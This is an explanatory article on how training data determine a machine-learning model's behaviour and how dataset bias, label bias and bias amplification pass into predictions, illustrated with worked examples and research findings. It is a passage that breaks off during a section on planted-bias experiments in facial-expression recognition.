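# How training data shape what a machine-learning model does, and how bias in a dataset reaches its predictions

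## How a trained model gets its behaviour from data

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out from examples, called training data, how to turn an input into an output. The result is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. Large language models, which write text and computer code, work on the same principle.

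A trained model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written line by line, so the examples do much of what a specification does in ordinary software. Faults in the examples, and injustices they record, can therefore reappear in the model's behaviour. People usually call this "biased data", a phrase that covers several problems with different remedies.

### Rules and examples

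A programmer can keep junk mail out of an inbox by writing a rule that moves any message containing the words "free money" to the junk folder. The rule does the same thing for every user until somebody edits it, and anyone can read it to find out why a message was moved.

The other way is to have the program count words in messages that a user has already sorted. If there are 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, the word "invoice" might appear in 40 of the spam messages (4%) and 10 of the legitimate ones (1%). The word is four times as common in spam, so it counts as evidence of spam. If the two kinds of mail are equally common and the filter has no other evidence, a message containing "invoice" has a 40 in 50, or 80%, chance of being spam.

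In an accountancy firm's mail, "invoice" might appear in 200 of 1,000 legitimate messages and still in 40 of 1,000 spam messages. When the same code runs on this mail, the ratio falls to 0.2 and the probability of spam falls to 40 in 240, about 17%. The word now counts in a message's favour instead of against it, although the code has not changed.

A working filter combines many such clues. In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues described one in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. It multiplies the ratios together, assuming for simplicity that the clues occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. They trained it on 1,538 sorted messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. When the filter used only words, 97.1% of the messages it marked as junk were junk. With extra clues, such as the type of address the sender wrote from, the figure rose to 100%. The filter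 also easily outperformed an existing set of handwritten rules.

People still chose what this filter looked at and what happened to its score, while the training mail set the weights. The researchers picked the extra clues themselves, some of them in a short brainstorming meeting. They also decided that the filter should junk a message only when the probability of spam exceeded 99.9%, because losing a real message is worse than seeing an unwanted one. At that threshold, the odds of spam have to exceed 999 to 1. "Invoice", with its ratio of 4, could never be enough on its own, so the other clues would have to supply a factor of about 250.

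### What training minimises

The textbook name for this kind of fitting is empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" here just means error, and "empirical" means measured on the examples at hand. In symbols:

θ̂ = the value of θ that minimises (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Each of the m training examples pairs an input xᵢ (a message) with its label yᵢ (spam or legitimate). The function f is the model, θ are its parameters, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for each wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the whole expression is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. The word-counting filter is fitted in a similar way, since the frequencies it stores are those that make the training mail most probable.

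Developers' intentions affect a trained model only through the examples they gather, the labels they attach, the loss they choose and the family of functions they allow. If users have been marking newsletters as spam because they could not find the unsubscribe link, a filter that minimises error on those labels will send newsletters to the spam folder, even if its developers did not intend it to. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a learner whose only information about the distribution of inputs and their correct labels comes from the training set.

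The developer wants low error on inputs the model has not met, which cannot be measured on the training set. The naive spam filter with which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David introduce the subject memorises every message the user has marked. Such a predictor can make no errors on the training set and still be useless, a failure called overfitting. In their running example, a newcomer to an island tries to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. A predictor that remembers each papaya already tasted, and answers "not tasty" for all others, makes no training errors. If half of all papayas are tasty, it misjudges half of the new ones.

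Designers usually restrict the family of functions a model can learn before training starts. Textbooks call this restriction an inductive bias, where "bias" is a technical term that does not imply unfairness. Even within a restricted family, many models may fit the data equally well but make different predictions on new inputs, a problem known as underspecification. The data alone therefore do not determine what a model does. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as a snapshot of a process shaped jointly by data, objectives, architecture and the dynamics of optimisation. A strange output is a reason to suspect the data, but it does not prove that they caused it.

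### Language models and written instructions

A language model is trained the same way. Its input is a stretch of text and its label is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) calls next-token prediction a simple objective that adapts to a wide range of language tasks after training. Nobody has to label anything at this stage because the text already contains the answers. The loss is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. A model trained on suppliers' cover notes will most likely continue "your invoice is" with "attached", while one trained on debt collectors' letters will most likely continue it with "overdue".

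When a user types "answer in French", the language model receives the sentence as input, and the computer does not execute it like a line of code. The model answers in French because its training data included many instructions followed by text that complied with them. Some of these examples occur by chance in ordinary web text, and developers add many more on purpose by pairing instructions with good responses. Without these added pairs, a model may well continue an instruction with another instruction, since lists of instructions are common on the web.

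A written statement of values also acts on a model through examples and optimisation. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a new constitution setting out how Claude should behave and why. The company uses it at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce synthetic training data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic asks readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that a model may end up with flawed values because of a flawed specification, a flawed training method, or both.

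Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training on desired behaviour can adopt different values, depending on which written specification an earlier stage of training covered.

### From raw material to training set

Before a model is fitted, people have to make a dataset, and they make choices at every step. The first three steps are collecting, sampling and labelling. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate these steps with a hypothetical system for approving loans. Its builders must decide whether the data should describe residents of one state, people who have applied for loans before, or people with credit cards. They will get records for only some of those people, and which ones depends on whether they use public records or a survey. Then they choose a label, such as whether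 a person repaid an earlier loan, which exists only for people whom a lender has previously approved.

The builders then clean the data, which for the loan system might mean estimating missing credit histories or merging detailed occupations into broad groups. They also divide the data. Of 1,000 records, they might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test. Because all three portions come from the same collection, a group missing from the 1,000 records is also missing from the test, and the model can score well without being tested on that group.

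For a language model, cleaning means turning raw web pages into plain text. Developers then filter, deduplicate and mix the text, though the order varies. Filtering removes documents by rule or by an automatic quality score. The rules in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes language models built to run on a user's own device, are typical. They keep documents of between 50 and 100,000 words that a language detector scores at 0.65 or higher for English. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automated filters can wrongly flag and suppress legitimate text in dialects such as African American English. The filter settings developers choose may therefore affect which varieties of English the model learns.

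Deduplication removes exact and near copies from the training data. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) says its purpose is to keep the data diverse. It also makes a model less likely to memorise passages that would otherwise appear many times. In *MobileLLM-R2*, deduplication removed 11.6% of all tokens, mostly copies shared between collections derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A separate pass removed 2.3 million documents, only 0.4% of the tokens, because they overlapped with test questions and the model could have scored well by having seen the answers.

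Mixing sets how much of each source the model sees. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes weighting sources so that the model sees more of the material its developers rate highly. A source that makes up 1% of a corpus makes up nearly 5% of the training if the model sees it five times and everything else once. The proportions in a model's training can therefore differ a good deal from those of the web and of the raw collection its developers might describe in public.

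Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, trains the model to predict the next token across the whole data mixture. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, chosen dataset. People or other models label this data by writing sample answers and judging which of two responses is better. Most older classifiers are trained only on labelled examples, without pretraining.

### What "good data" means

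Developers often speak of data quality as if it were one quantity, like purity in a metal. It is really a set of properties, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on the next. Four of them matter most here:

- Accuracy: the recorded values and labels are correct.
- Coverage: the data include the people and situations that the model will meet in use.
- Consistency: the same thing gets the same value wherever it appears.
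- Relevance to use: the data bear on the question that the model has to answer.

The international standard ISO/IEC *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) similarly lists accuracy, completeness and consistency as distinct characteristics, and lists balance, relevance and representativeness separately from them.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, define quality as fitness for a stated use, and they use a real file to show that a good score may mean little. The file holds 303 heart patients' records from the Cleveland Clinic, donated to a public repository in 1988. Only 6 cells are empty, so it is 99.9% complete. No value breaks the format rules and no record appears twice. Accuracy cannot be scored without the clinic's own records for the same patients, and consistency cannot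 be scored because there is no second version to compare. The data are fine for teaching, but because they are 38 years old, the authors judge them unfit for any clinical use.

They then fill the six empty cells with the most common value in each column. This raises completeness to 100%, but the clinic never recorded those six values.

### Two meanings of bias, and five kinds

In statistics, a sample is biased when it differs systematically from the population it is supposed to represent. In ordinary speech, and in most writing about fairness, bias means unjust treatment of a group. A dataset can be biased in one sense but not the other. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A set of pictures in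 which 5% of the chief executives are women matches that population exactly, so a statistician would find no bias in it. Someone worried about stereotypes might still object to it, and might prefer a set in which half are women, even though that set would be heavily biased in the statistical sense. Measurement can't settle which set is right, because the disagreement is about what the search results are for.

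"Dataset bias" has to cover both a systematic difference between a dataset and the population or quantity it is meant to represent, and an unjust pattern that the dataset records accurately. Suresh and Guttag's 2021 framework classifies bias by the point at which it arises, and four of the five kinds below come from it. The examples are invented.

**Historical bias** exists in the world before anyone collects data. For decades a bank refused business loans to women unless a husband co-signed. Its loan records are complete and correct, but a model trained on them to approve loans will reproduce the policy.

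**Representation bias** arises when the data contain too few examples of a group for the model to work well on it. For example, a company might train a crop-disease app on photographs from large lowland farms and find that it fails on the varieties that hill farmers grow. This can happen even when the sample perfectly reflects the population. If 5% of patients are pregnant women, they will make up only 5% of such a sample, so the model has fewer examples to learn from for them than for other patients.

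**Measurement bias** comes from recording the wrong thing, or recording the right thing unevenly. For example, a water company might train a model to predict leaks using customers' phone calls as the label. A street of holiday homes that are empty all winter would then appear to have few leaks, because nobody is there to report them. The calls are a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters.

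**Labelling bias** comes from the people who label the data. For example, a forum might hire reviewers to mark abusive posts, but if none of them speaks a regional dialect in which a certain insult is a friendly greeting, they could mark the greeting as abuse. Suresh and Guttag include annotators' prejudices under measurement bias, but a separate category is useful because the remedies differ. The water company needs a different label, whereas the forum could keep its label and hire different reviewers.

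**Aggregation bias** arises when one model is used for groups in which the same input means different things. A resting pulse of 110 is normal in a toddler but a warning sign in an adult. If a hospital trains a single alarm on data from both, without including the patient's age, the alarm will not suit either group.

A real dataset can have several of these problems at once. Telling them apart matters because they need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. In the second, a colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and the new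 ratings reflect the same prejudice.

Collecting more data corrects faults in sampling but not faults in the labels. It also doesn't correct faults in the world that the labels describe, unless the collector deliberately over-samples some cases. Correcting aggregation bias requires changing the model or its inputs. Suresh and Guttag also identify biases that enter later, through the training objective, the choice of test or how people use the finished system, and they caution against blaming the data for everything.

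### What kinds of evidence there are

The heart-attack and hiring cases are thought experiments. Finding out how much of a real model's behaviour comes from its data requires several kinds of evidence. Researchers can use theory to derive what must follow from a given fault under stated assumptions, including when a model will exaggerate a pattern in its data (bias amplification). In controlled experiments, they test cause and effect by planting a known skew, or changing which text a language model learns from, and comparing the result with a model trained without the change. They can also use tracing methods to estimate which training examples contributed to a single output.

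Auditors can count what is in a dataset, but they cannot tell from this whether any model learned what they found. Researchers who study deployed systems can document errors that affected real people, but they often lack access to the training data that might explain those errors. Surveys and interviews with the people who collect, label and clean data can show how faults get in, and whether the datasheets and legal records meant to disclose them match what was done.

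## Theory: how skewed or faulty data lead to skewed predictions

Training selects the parameters that give the lowest average error on the examples, and this alone explains several kinds of skewed prediction. If the dataset is small enough, anyone can work out the best rule by hand and see which people it predicts badly for. Applying the same reasoning to real models requires assumptions that become harder to defend as the models grow.

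### One rule for two groups

Suppose a clinic has records of 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, all with a raised reading on the same blood test. In group A, 90% have a certain disease, compared with 40% in group B. A model has to predict from the reading whether each person has the disease. It has no information about group, so it must give all 1,000 people the same answer. Predicting "yes" is wrong for 90 people in A and 60 in B, or 15% of the total. Predicting "no" is wrong for 850 people. The model therefore makes the fewest errors by predicting "yes" for everyone, which is wrong for 10% of group A and 60% of group B.

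Every record in this example is correct, and each person counts equally in the average error. If the model received each person's group as an input, it could predict "no" for B. That would cut B's error to 40% but the average only from 15% to 13%, so a developer who watches the average might not think the extra input worth collecting.

More data in the same proportions would not change the rule, and neither would including equal numbers from each group. With 500 people from each, "yes" is right for 65% of people overall, so it is still the better single answer. Group B would have to make up more than 80% of the data for the rule to change to "no", which would then be wrong for 90% of group A. Extra records from group B help only if the model can tell the groups apart.

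A model with many parameters arrives at its rule gradually. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the average loss. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, write that direction as a weighted sum:

pull on the parameters = (A's share of the data × pull from A's errors) + (B's share × pull from B's errors)

In the clinic example, the two weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The paper's own example is software that scores students' science answers. High-scoring answers from students still learning English made up less than 1% of the data, so the model learns what a good answer looks like largely from other students' answers.

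A large model may have room for a rule that suits both the majority and the minority, but training can take a long time to find it. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) compare the solution that training would reach on the majority's data alone, which they call stereotypical, with the solution for all the data. They prove that when the minority's contribution to the loss is small and smooth enough, the two kinds of solution come in closely spaced pairs. The loss is nearly flat between the two solutions in a pair, so training moves slowly there.

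In an experiment on an image task where the minority made up about 3% of the data, a standard network needed 469 passes through the data on average to get from the stereotypical solution to its partner, although its parameters had to change by only 0.6%. Developers often stop training after a few hundred passes.

### Labels that are wrong for one group

If a model minimises squared error, its best prediction for people with identical inputs is the average of their labels. If seven of ten such people have the label 1 and three have 0, the best prediction is 0.7. With enough data, the model therefore learns the expected value of the recorded label given the inputs. If that label is a proxy, the model learns the expected value of the proxy, however closely the proxy tracks the quantity that matters.

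Purely random errors do limited damage. Suppose a clerk flips 10% of all labels at random. People whose true chance of "yes" is 90% then get a learned score of 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and people whose true chance is 30% get 34%. The scores move towards 50%, but none crosses it and their order stays the same.

Errors that depend on the group are more serious. Suppose all patients in two groups have an 80% chance of needing extra care, but the records capture 90% of the need in group A and only 60% in group B, perhaps because group B's patients live further from a hospital. A model that is trained on these records and can tell the groups apart predicts a 72% chance for group A and 48% for group B. If the hospital refers everyone above 50%, only group A's patients get the extra care.

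Testing the model on the same records would not reveal the bias, because 48% of B's patients do have a recorded need. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a proxy label as biased if the same score, even from the best possible model of that label, corresponds to different true outcomes in different groups. In the example, a score of 48% corresponds to an 80% chance of real need in B but only 53% in A. The paper's motivating case is a health-care algorithm that used spending as a proxy for medical need.

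They also point out that fitting a separate model to each group can directly introduce unfairness when the proxy is biased. In the clinic, however, knowing the group helped. If the hospital's model could not tell the groups apart, and the groups were equally large, it would give everyone a score of 60%, which is too low, but equally so for patients with equal need.

Deleting the group column may not remove all information about group membership, since other inputs, such as a postcode, can reveal it. In experiments, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias harmed fairness more when the remaining features were better predictors of group membership. Removing those features reduced the harm when they were strongly linked to group membership.

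Extra inputs can also make a model worse at predicting what its users care about. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider a model that predicts future arrests as a proxy for future crime. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again, yet more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

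Their general result is that developers should leave out a feature if, among people who match on the other inputs, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. Extra information generally helps when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. Developers can calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy, but they usually have to guess its correlation with the true outcome because nobody recorded that outcome.

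Faulty labels can also defeat attempts to make a classifier fair. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which all of group A's labels are correct and a random quarter of group B's are wrong. The developer requires the classifier to find the same share of positive cases in both groups. The best classifier that meets this requirement finds 50% of the recorded positives in each group, so it looks fair. Judged by the true labels, however, it finds half of the positives in A and two-thirds of those in B. Without the requirement, the classifier would have found all the positives in A.

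### Why a model can exaggerate its data

A model's predictions can also be more skewed than its training data. Tokas, Nair and Kerner report in *DPA* (2024) that women appear in 67% of the pictures labelled "cooking" in imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled by activity. Suppose a model must predict either "woman" or "man" for cooking pictures in which the cook is hidden. "Woman" is right 67% of the time, so the model is most accurate if it predicts "woman" every time. The share of women then rises from 67% in the data to 100% in the predictions.

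The model could instead sample its answers, labeling a random 67% of the pictures "woman" and the rest "man". This keeps the share at 67%, but only 56% of the labels are correct (0.67² + 0.33²). The amplification comes from converting a correct probability into a single best answer.

Real models usually have some information. If the cook is clearly visible in 60% of the pictures and hidden in the other 40%, a model that gets every visible case right and predicts "woman" for the rest will predict "woman" 80% of the time. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, for any model whose probabilities are right on average. With no information, the model always predicts the most common answer, and with perfect information, its predictions match the true shares. The excess, meaning how far an answer's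 share of the predictions exceeds its true share, can't be larger than the average probability that the model assigns to wrong answers. In the cooking example, the excess is 13 percentage points and the limit is about 18.

A slight imbalance may be enough to start this amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the inputs barely separate two classes, even the optimal classifier can predict one of them nearly always. How easily a model can recognise a person's group also matters. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues found that trained image classifiers amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class they had to predict.

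Dong and colleagues' main example is a commercial file that contains guesses of American voters' race. In North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register, the file's labels undercounted African Americans by 28.2%. Errors in the underlying probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this, and choosing the most likely race for each voter accounted for the other 11.9. Sampling the labels from the probabilities instead removed the second part but reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 77.6%. Dong and colleagues did better by labelling all the voters together so that the totals matched the model's probabilities. This gave an accuracy of 84.1%, but it could not remove the errors already in the probabilities.

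Amplified answers can then become training data for the next model, in what is called a feedback loop. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a dataset that grows in rounds. In each round people add m new labelled examples, and the current model labels another k. If a newly trained model never shifts the share of an answer by more than δ from its training data, the total drift stays below

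((m + k) / m) × δ

however many rounds there are. With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, and a δ of 2 percentage points, the drift can't exceed 10 points.

The guarantee depends on δ being small, which is likely for a model that samples its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a set of photographs in which nobody can tell doctors from nurses and two-thirds of the people are nurses. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, so δ is at least 33 points. The formula then gives a limit above 100 points, so there is no useful guarantee. The proof also assumes that people keep adding examples that look like the original ones, and that the model's labels do not change which photographs people take.

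### Measuring amplification

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) proposed the first measure of how much a model amplifies a bias in its training data. For an activity such as cooking, the measure compares a group's share of the training examples with its share of the model's predictions. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found that this measure ignores negative correlations, mishandles groups of unequal size and mixes up two kinds of error.

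Their replacement considers every pair of a group a and a task t, where a task is something the model must recognise, such as painting. It first asks whether a and t occur together more often than chance would produce in the training data. It then calculates a change, Δ, in one of two directions:

- From group to task: Δ = P(model predicts t, given group a) − P(t, given group a)
- From task to group: Δ = P(model predicts a, given task t) − P(a, given task t)

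The score is the average of Δ over all pairs, with the sign of Δ reversed for pairs that are not positively linked. A positive score means that the model has strengthened the existing links.

For example, suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a set of pictures are painting. If a model predicts "painting" for 90% of the women and 15% of the men, the women's rate rises 15 points from 75%, and the men's falls 10 points from 25%. Both changes strengthen the existing pattern, so the score is the average of 0.15 and 0.10, or 0.125.

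In another of their examples, a task applies to 30 of 90 people in a large group and 20 of 30 in a small one. The task is linked to the small group, where the rate is twice as high, but the 2017 measure links it to the large group because its size gives it 60% of the cases. If a model predicts the task for everyone in the small group and nobody in the large one, the 2017 measure gives −0.6, as if the bias had shrunk, while the directional measure gives +0.33, which correctly shows that it grew.

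Measuring bias separately in each direction helps to locate the fault. On one set of photographs, Wang and Russakovsky found that a model predicted too many men in pictures with keyboards but too few keyboards in pictures with men, so the component to fix was the one that predicted gender.

A model that makes no mistakes scores zero on this measure, so the measure suits cases where the data are right and the model exaggerates them. It does not detect historical bias, because a model that perfectly imitated the bank that refused women loans without a husband's signature would also score zero.

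The directional measure also has a blind spot when the groups are balanced. Suppose half of the cooking pictures show women, but most of those women wear hairnets and the men do not. If no label mentions hairnets, a model may still learn to connect them with women and cooking. The measure assumes that balanced labels leave nothing to amplify. Tokas and colleagues designed DPA, short for directional predictability amplification, to catch such cases. It trains a small auxiliary model to predict the true task labels from the group, and another to predict the original model's task predictions from the group. If their success rates are D and M, then

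DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

and swapping the roles of group and task gives the other direction. Before comparing them, the method adds random errors to the true labels until they are only as accurate as the model's predictions, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as bias.

DPA works on balanced data, distinguishes increases from decreases, and always lies between −1 and 1. Because it measures relative change, a rise in predictability from 0.90 to 0.95 scores only about 0.03, while a rise from 0 to 0.05 scores the maximum of 1. Tokas and colleagues see this as an advantage because a new bias worries them more than a slightly stronger old one. But any rise from exactly zero scores 1, however small, so readers need to look at D and M alongside DPA.

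### Equal test scores, different models

Each example so far has had one best rule, but large models usually have many. This problem is called underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues drew wide attention to it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

Suppose a factory trains a model to spot cracked parts, but all the cracked parts were photographed under a yellow lamp and all the sound ones in daylight. "Reject parts with cracks" and "reject parts in yellow light" both make no errors on the training data or on test pictures held back from the same collection, so a larger test set of that kind would not separate them. A model that looks for cracks will reject a cracked part photographed in daylight, but one that uses the yellow light as a shortcut will accept it.

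For a simple linear model, we can calculate which of these rules training favours. Let the colour reading be +10 in yellow light and −10 in daylight, and let the crack reading be +1 for a crack and −1 for none. The model multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results, and rejects the part if the total is positive. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error increases them in proportion to the size of the readings, stopping at 10/101 for colour and 1/101 for cracks. Colour then supplies 99% of the output. A cracked part photographed in daylight scores (−100 + 1)/101, or about −0.98, so the model passes it as sound.

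Larger networks similarly favor features that are easy to learn, but "easy" is harder to define for them. It depends on the architecture and training method as well as the data, so it can't be determined from the size of the inputs alone.

Even without a shortcut, an average can hide large differences between groups. On a test set with the clinic's proportions, 900 people from A and 100 from B, two models that each make 100 mistakes are both 90% accurate. One could make 90 mistakes in A and 10 in B, an error rate of 10% in both groups, while the other makes 40 in A and 60 in B, error rates of about 4% and 60%. Wang and Russakovsky note that changing the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, has relatively little effect on accuracy but appears to affect fairness more. They recommend reporting fairness measures with confidence intervals over several training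 runs.

### How much bias gets through, and when an auditor can see it

Some theories go further and predict the size of the effect. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, study what they call differential sampling bias. It arises when, within one subgroup, people with the outcome "yes" are more likely to enter the training data than people with "no". If this multiplies the odds of "yes" by Δ (a different quantity from the change in the amplification measure), a true probability p becomes

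Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

Suppose 30% of a subgroup reoffend, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the bias doubles those odds (Δ = 2), they become 6 to 7 in the training data, a rate of about 46%. A flexible model with enough of this data will predict a rate of about 46% for the subgroup, so the whole bias passes into its predictions.

In this theory, the auditor has test records free of the bias. A search program called Bias Scan looks through subgroups defined by combinations of attributes, such as women under 25, and finds the one whose predictions most clearly overshoot the real outcomes. Each person in the affected subgroup adds, on average, about ln(Δp + 1 − p) − p ln Δ to the subgroup's score. Limiting false alarms to 5% requires a score above roughly 0.202M + 0.86√M, where M is the number of distinct combinations of attributes in the test data.

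If M is 100, the threshold is about 29. When the true rate is 30% and the odds are doubled, each person adds about 0.054 toward it, so the auditor needs test records for roughly 530 people in the subgroup. If the odds are only 25% too high, the auditor needs about 5,400. A careful audit may therefore miss a moderate bias against a small group.

The theorems require that every combination of attributes in the test data also appear in the training data, that no outcome be certain, and that the model be able to learn the biased pattern exactly. Ravishankar and colleagues saw the effect of failing the last requirement when they added a bias against white women to data on 7,214 defendants in Florida. A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up the effects of separate attributes, couldn't represent a bias against that combination. It learned weaker biases against all women and all white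 people instead, and the auditor's program then flagged a subgroup that overlapped only about 40% with the right one. Adding a term for white women to the model brought the results back into line with the theory.

They also tested the theory on 760,489 stops by New York police, where the bias was already in the records. They compared the full data with only the stops that were likely to turn up a weapon. The observed bias score was about 16% lower than predicted, probably because the theory used one value of Δ for everyone, though the bias affected people to different degrees.

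Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, ask how the size of a model affects groups. They use "amplification" for something different from the cooking example, namely a gap in error between groups. They compare one model trained on both groups with two models trained on one group each:

amplification = (gap in error under the shared model) / (gap in error under the separate models)

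If separate models have errors of 10% and 14%, and the shared model has errors of 12% and 20%, the gap doubles from 4 points to 8, so the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

Their theory predicts this ratio for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They imitate networks of different sizes by first passing the inputs through a random linear layer of adjustable width. The ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no shortcuts. It tends to be high when parameters outnumber examples, especially if the number of input features is close to the number of examples. A stronger penalty or shorter training brings it back towards 1. Balancing a dataset therefore does not guarantee that a model won't amplify bias, and changing only the model's size may change how fairly it performs.

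Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap between them. Subramonian and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels on images of red digits and 25% of those on green digits, then trained a small network on both. The bad labels made a model trained only on green digits less accurate. The shared model did about equally well on both colours, because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red examples. This matched their prediction, although the network was more complex than the models in their theory.

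The mathematics is exact only in the limit where the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow together in fixed proportions. It also assumes data that roughly follow a normal distribution, with no missing values. The random layer is a more serious restriction, because real networks learn their own features during training. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that a model with random features often cannot learn even a single neuron of a common non-linear type. The theory may therefore omit some causes of amplification.

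Bachoc and colleagues do not assume a linear model, but their proof needs each solution to be isolated, with the loss curving upward in every direction around it. Large networks often have continuous ranges of equally good solutions, unless the developer adds a penalty that selects one. Bachoc and colleagues say that a general theory of amplification in modern machine learning is still largely an open problem.

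The gap between theory and practice is wider for language models. The theories above cover a fixed set of groups and one round of training on one loss, except for Taori and Hashimoto's, which repeats the same training on a growing dataset. A language model is pretrained and then fine-tuned on different data with different objectives, and few of its training documents have group labels. The derivations show how a skew in the corpus could reach the model's answers, but not which skews will survive every stage of training, or how strongly.

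## Experiments that plant a known bias in a dataset

Researchers can measure how much of a bias in a dataset reaches a model's predictions by planting the bias themselves. They start with a dataset in which group and label are unrelated, or discard examples until they are, and then add a correlation of known strength between the two. They train one model on the altered data and another on data without the correlation, and compare their predictions. They repeat this several times because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance.

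Some researchers then add the model's own predictions to its training data, to see whether a small bias stays small over many rounds.

### Inverted pictures

Hall and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind in 2022. They inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, to create a group that a model could recognise easily but that had nothing to do with its task. The pictures came from two standard collections, Fashion MNIST, which contains clothing, and CIFAR-100, which contains 100 kinds of animals and everyday things. In each run, they randomly labelled half of the categories positive and the other half negative, and the model had to classify each picture as positive or negative.

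Hall and colleagues set the size of the bias with a single number, ε. They inverted each positive picture with probability ½ − ε and each negative one with probability ½ + ε. If ε is 0, inversion is unrelated to a picture's class, and if ε is ½, it predicts the class perfectly. At 0.3, 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted, so a model that used only inversion would be right 80% of the time. It would call every inverted picture negative, although only 80% of them are, and would score 0.2 on the directional measure of amplification.

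The trained networks consistently amplified the planted bias when it was partial. Amplification generally grew with the bias until the bias neared its maximum, leaving little room for more. With CIFAR-100, the amplification score fell below zero at the maximum bias. Hall and colleagues suspect this is because a network is only 96% accurate at detecting whether those pictures are inverted.

The effect of model size was less obvious. The researchers varied the number of layers from 8 to 110, the width of the layers, and the penalty on large parameters. In each case, amplification was lowest in the middle of the range. They suggest that a small network cannot learn the objects well and relies on inversion instead, while a large one can learn both the objects and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident. The penalty that minimised amplification was almost three times the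 one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes a model only for accuracy may choose a more biased version.

More training data always improved accuracy, but amplification first rose and then fell. When trained on a tenth of the pictures, the network probably memorised chance patterns in the sample and did not learn the planted link well enough to exaggerate it. A low amplification score can therefore come from a poor model. Overconfidence, meaning that a model is right less often than its predicted probabilities imply, also had no consistent relationship with amplification. As overconfidence grew, amplification fell in the smaller networks and rose in the larger ones.

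The clearest pattern was that amplification was high early in training and declined as accuracy improved. It was high because the networks were already accurate on pictures that fitted the planted link but very inaccurate on the rest. To check whether this happened because inversion is easy to see, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles. The network now had to classify pictures as inverted or not, and the kind of object became the group. After the swap, predictions early in training were less biased than the data.

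Researchers confirmed that visibility matters by overlaying two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. The model amplified the bias only when the group's picture was more visible. Stopping training early can therefore leave a model relying on whatever is easiest to recognise, which fits Bachoc and colleagues' proof that training moves away from stereotypical solutions slowly.

### Scarce groups and stereotyped groups

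Inversion ties a group to a label. A dataset can also contain very few members of a group without tying them to any label. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) compared how these two faults affect facial-expression recognition, in which a model names the emotion shown in a photograph of a face.

The researchers started from about 283,000 labelled photographs and, separately for gender and race, discarded some until every group was equally common within each emotion. Then they removed more photographs to create a bias, keeping the size of the dataset and the share of each emotion fixed so that neither could explain the results. In the first experiment, they varied the share of women, or of white people, by the same amount in every emotion. In the second, they varied it only among happy faces, and in the third, in opposite directions among angry and sad faces.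 They trained 198 networks in all.

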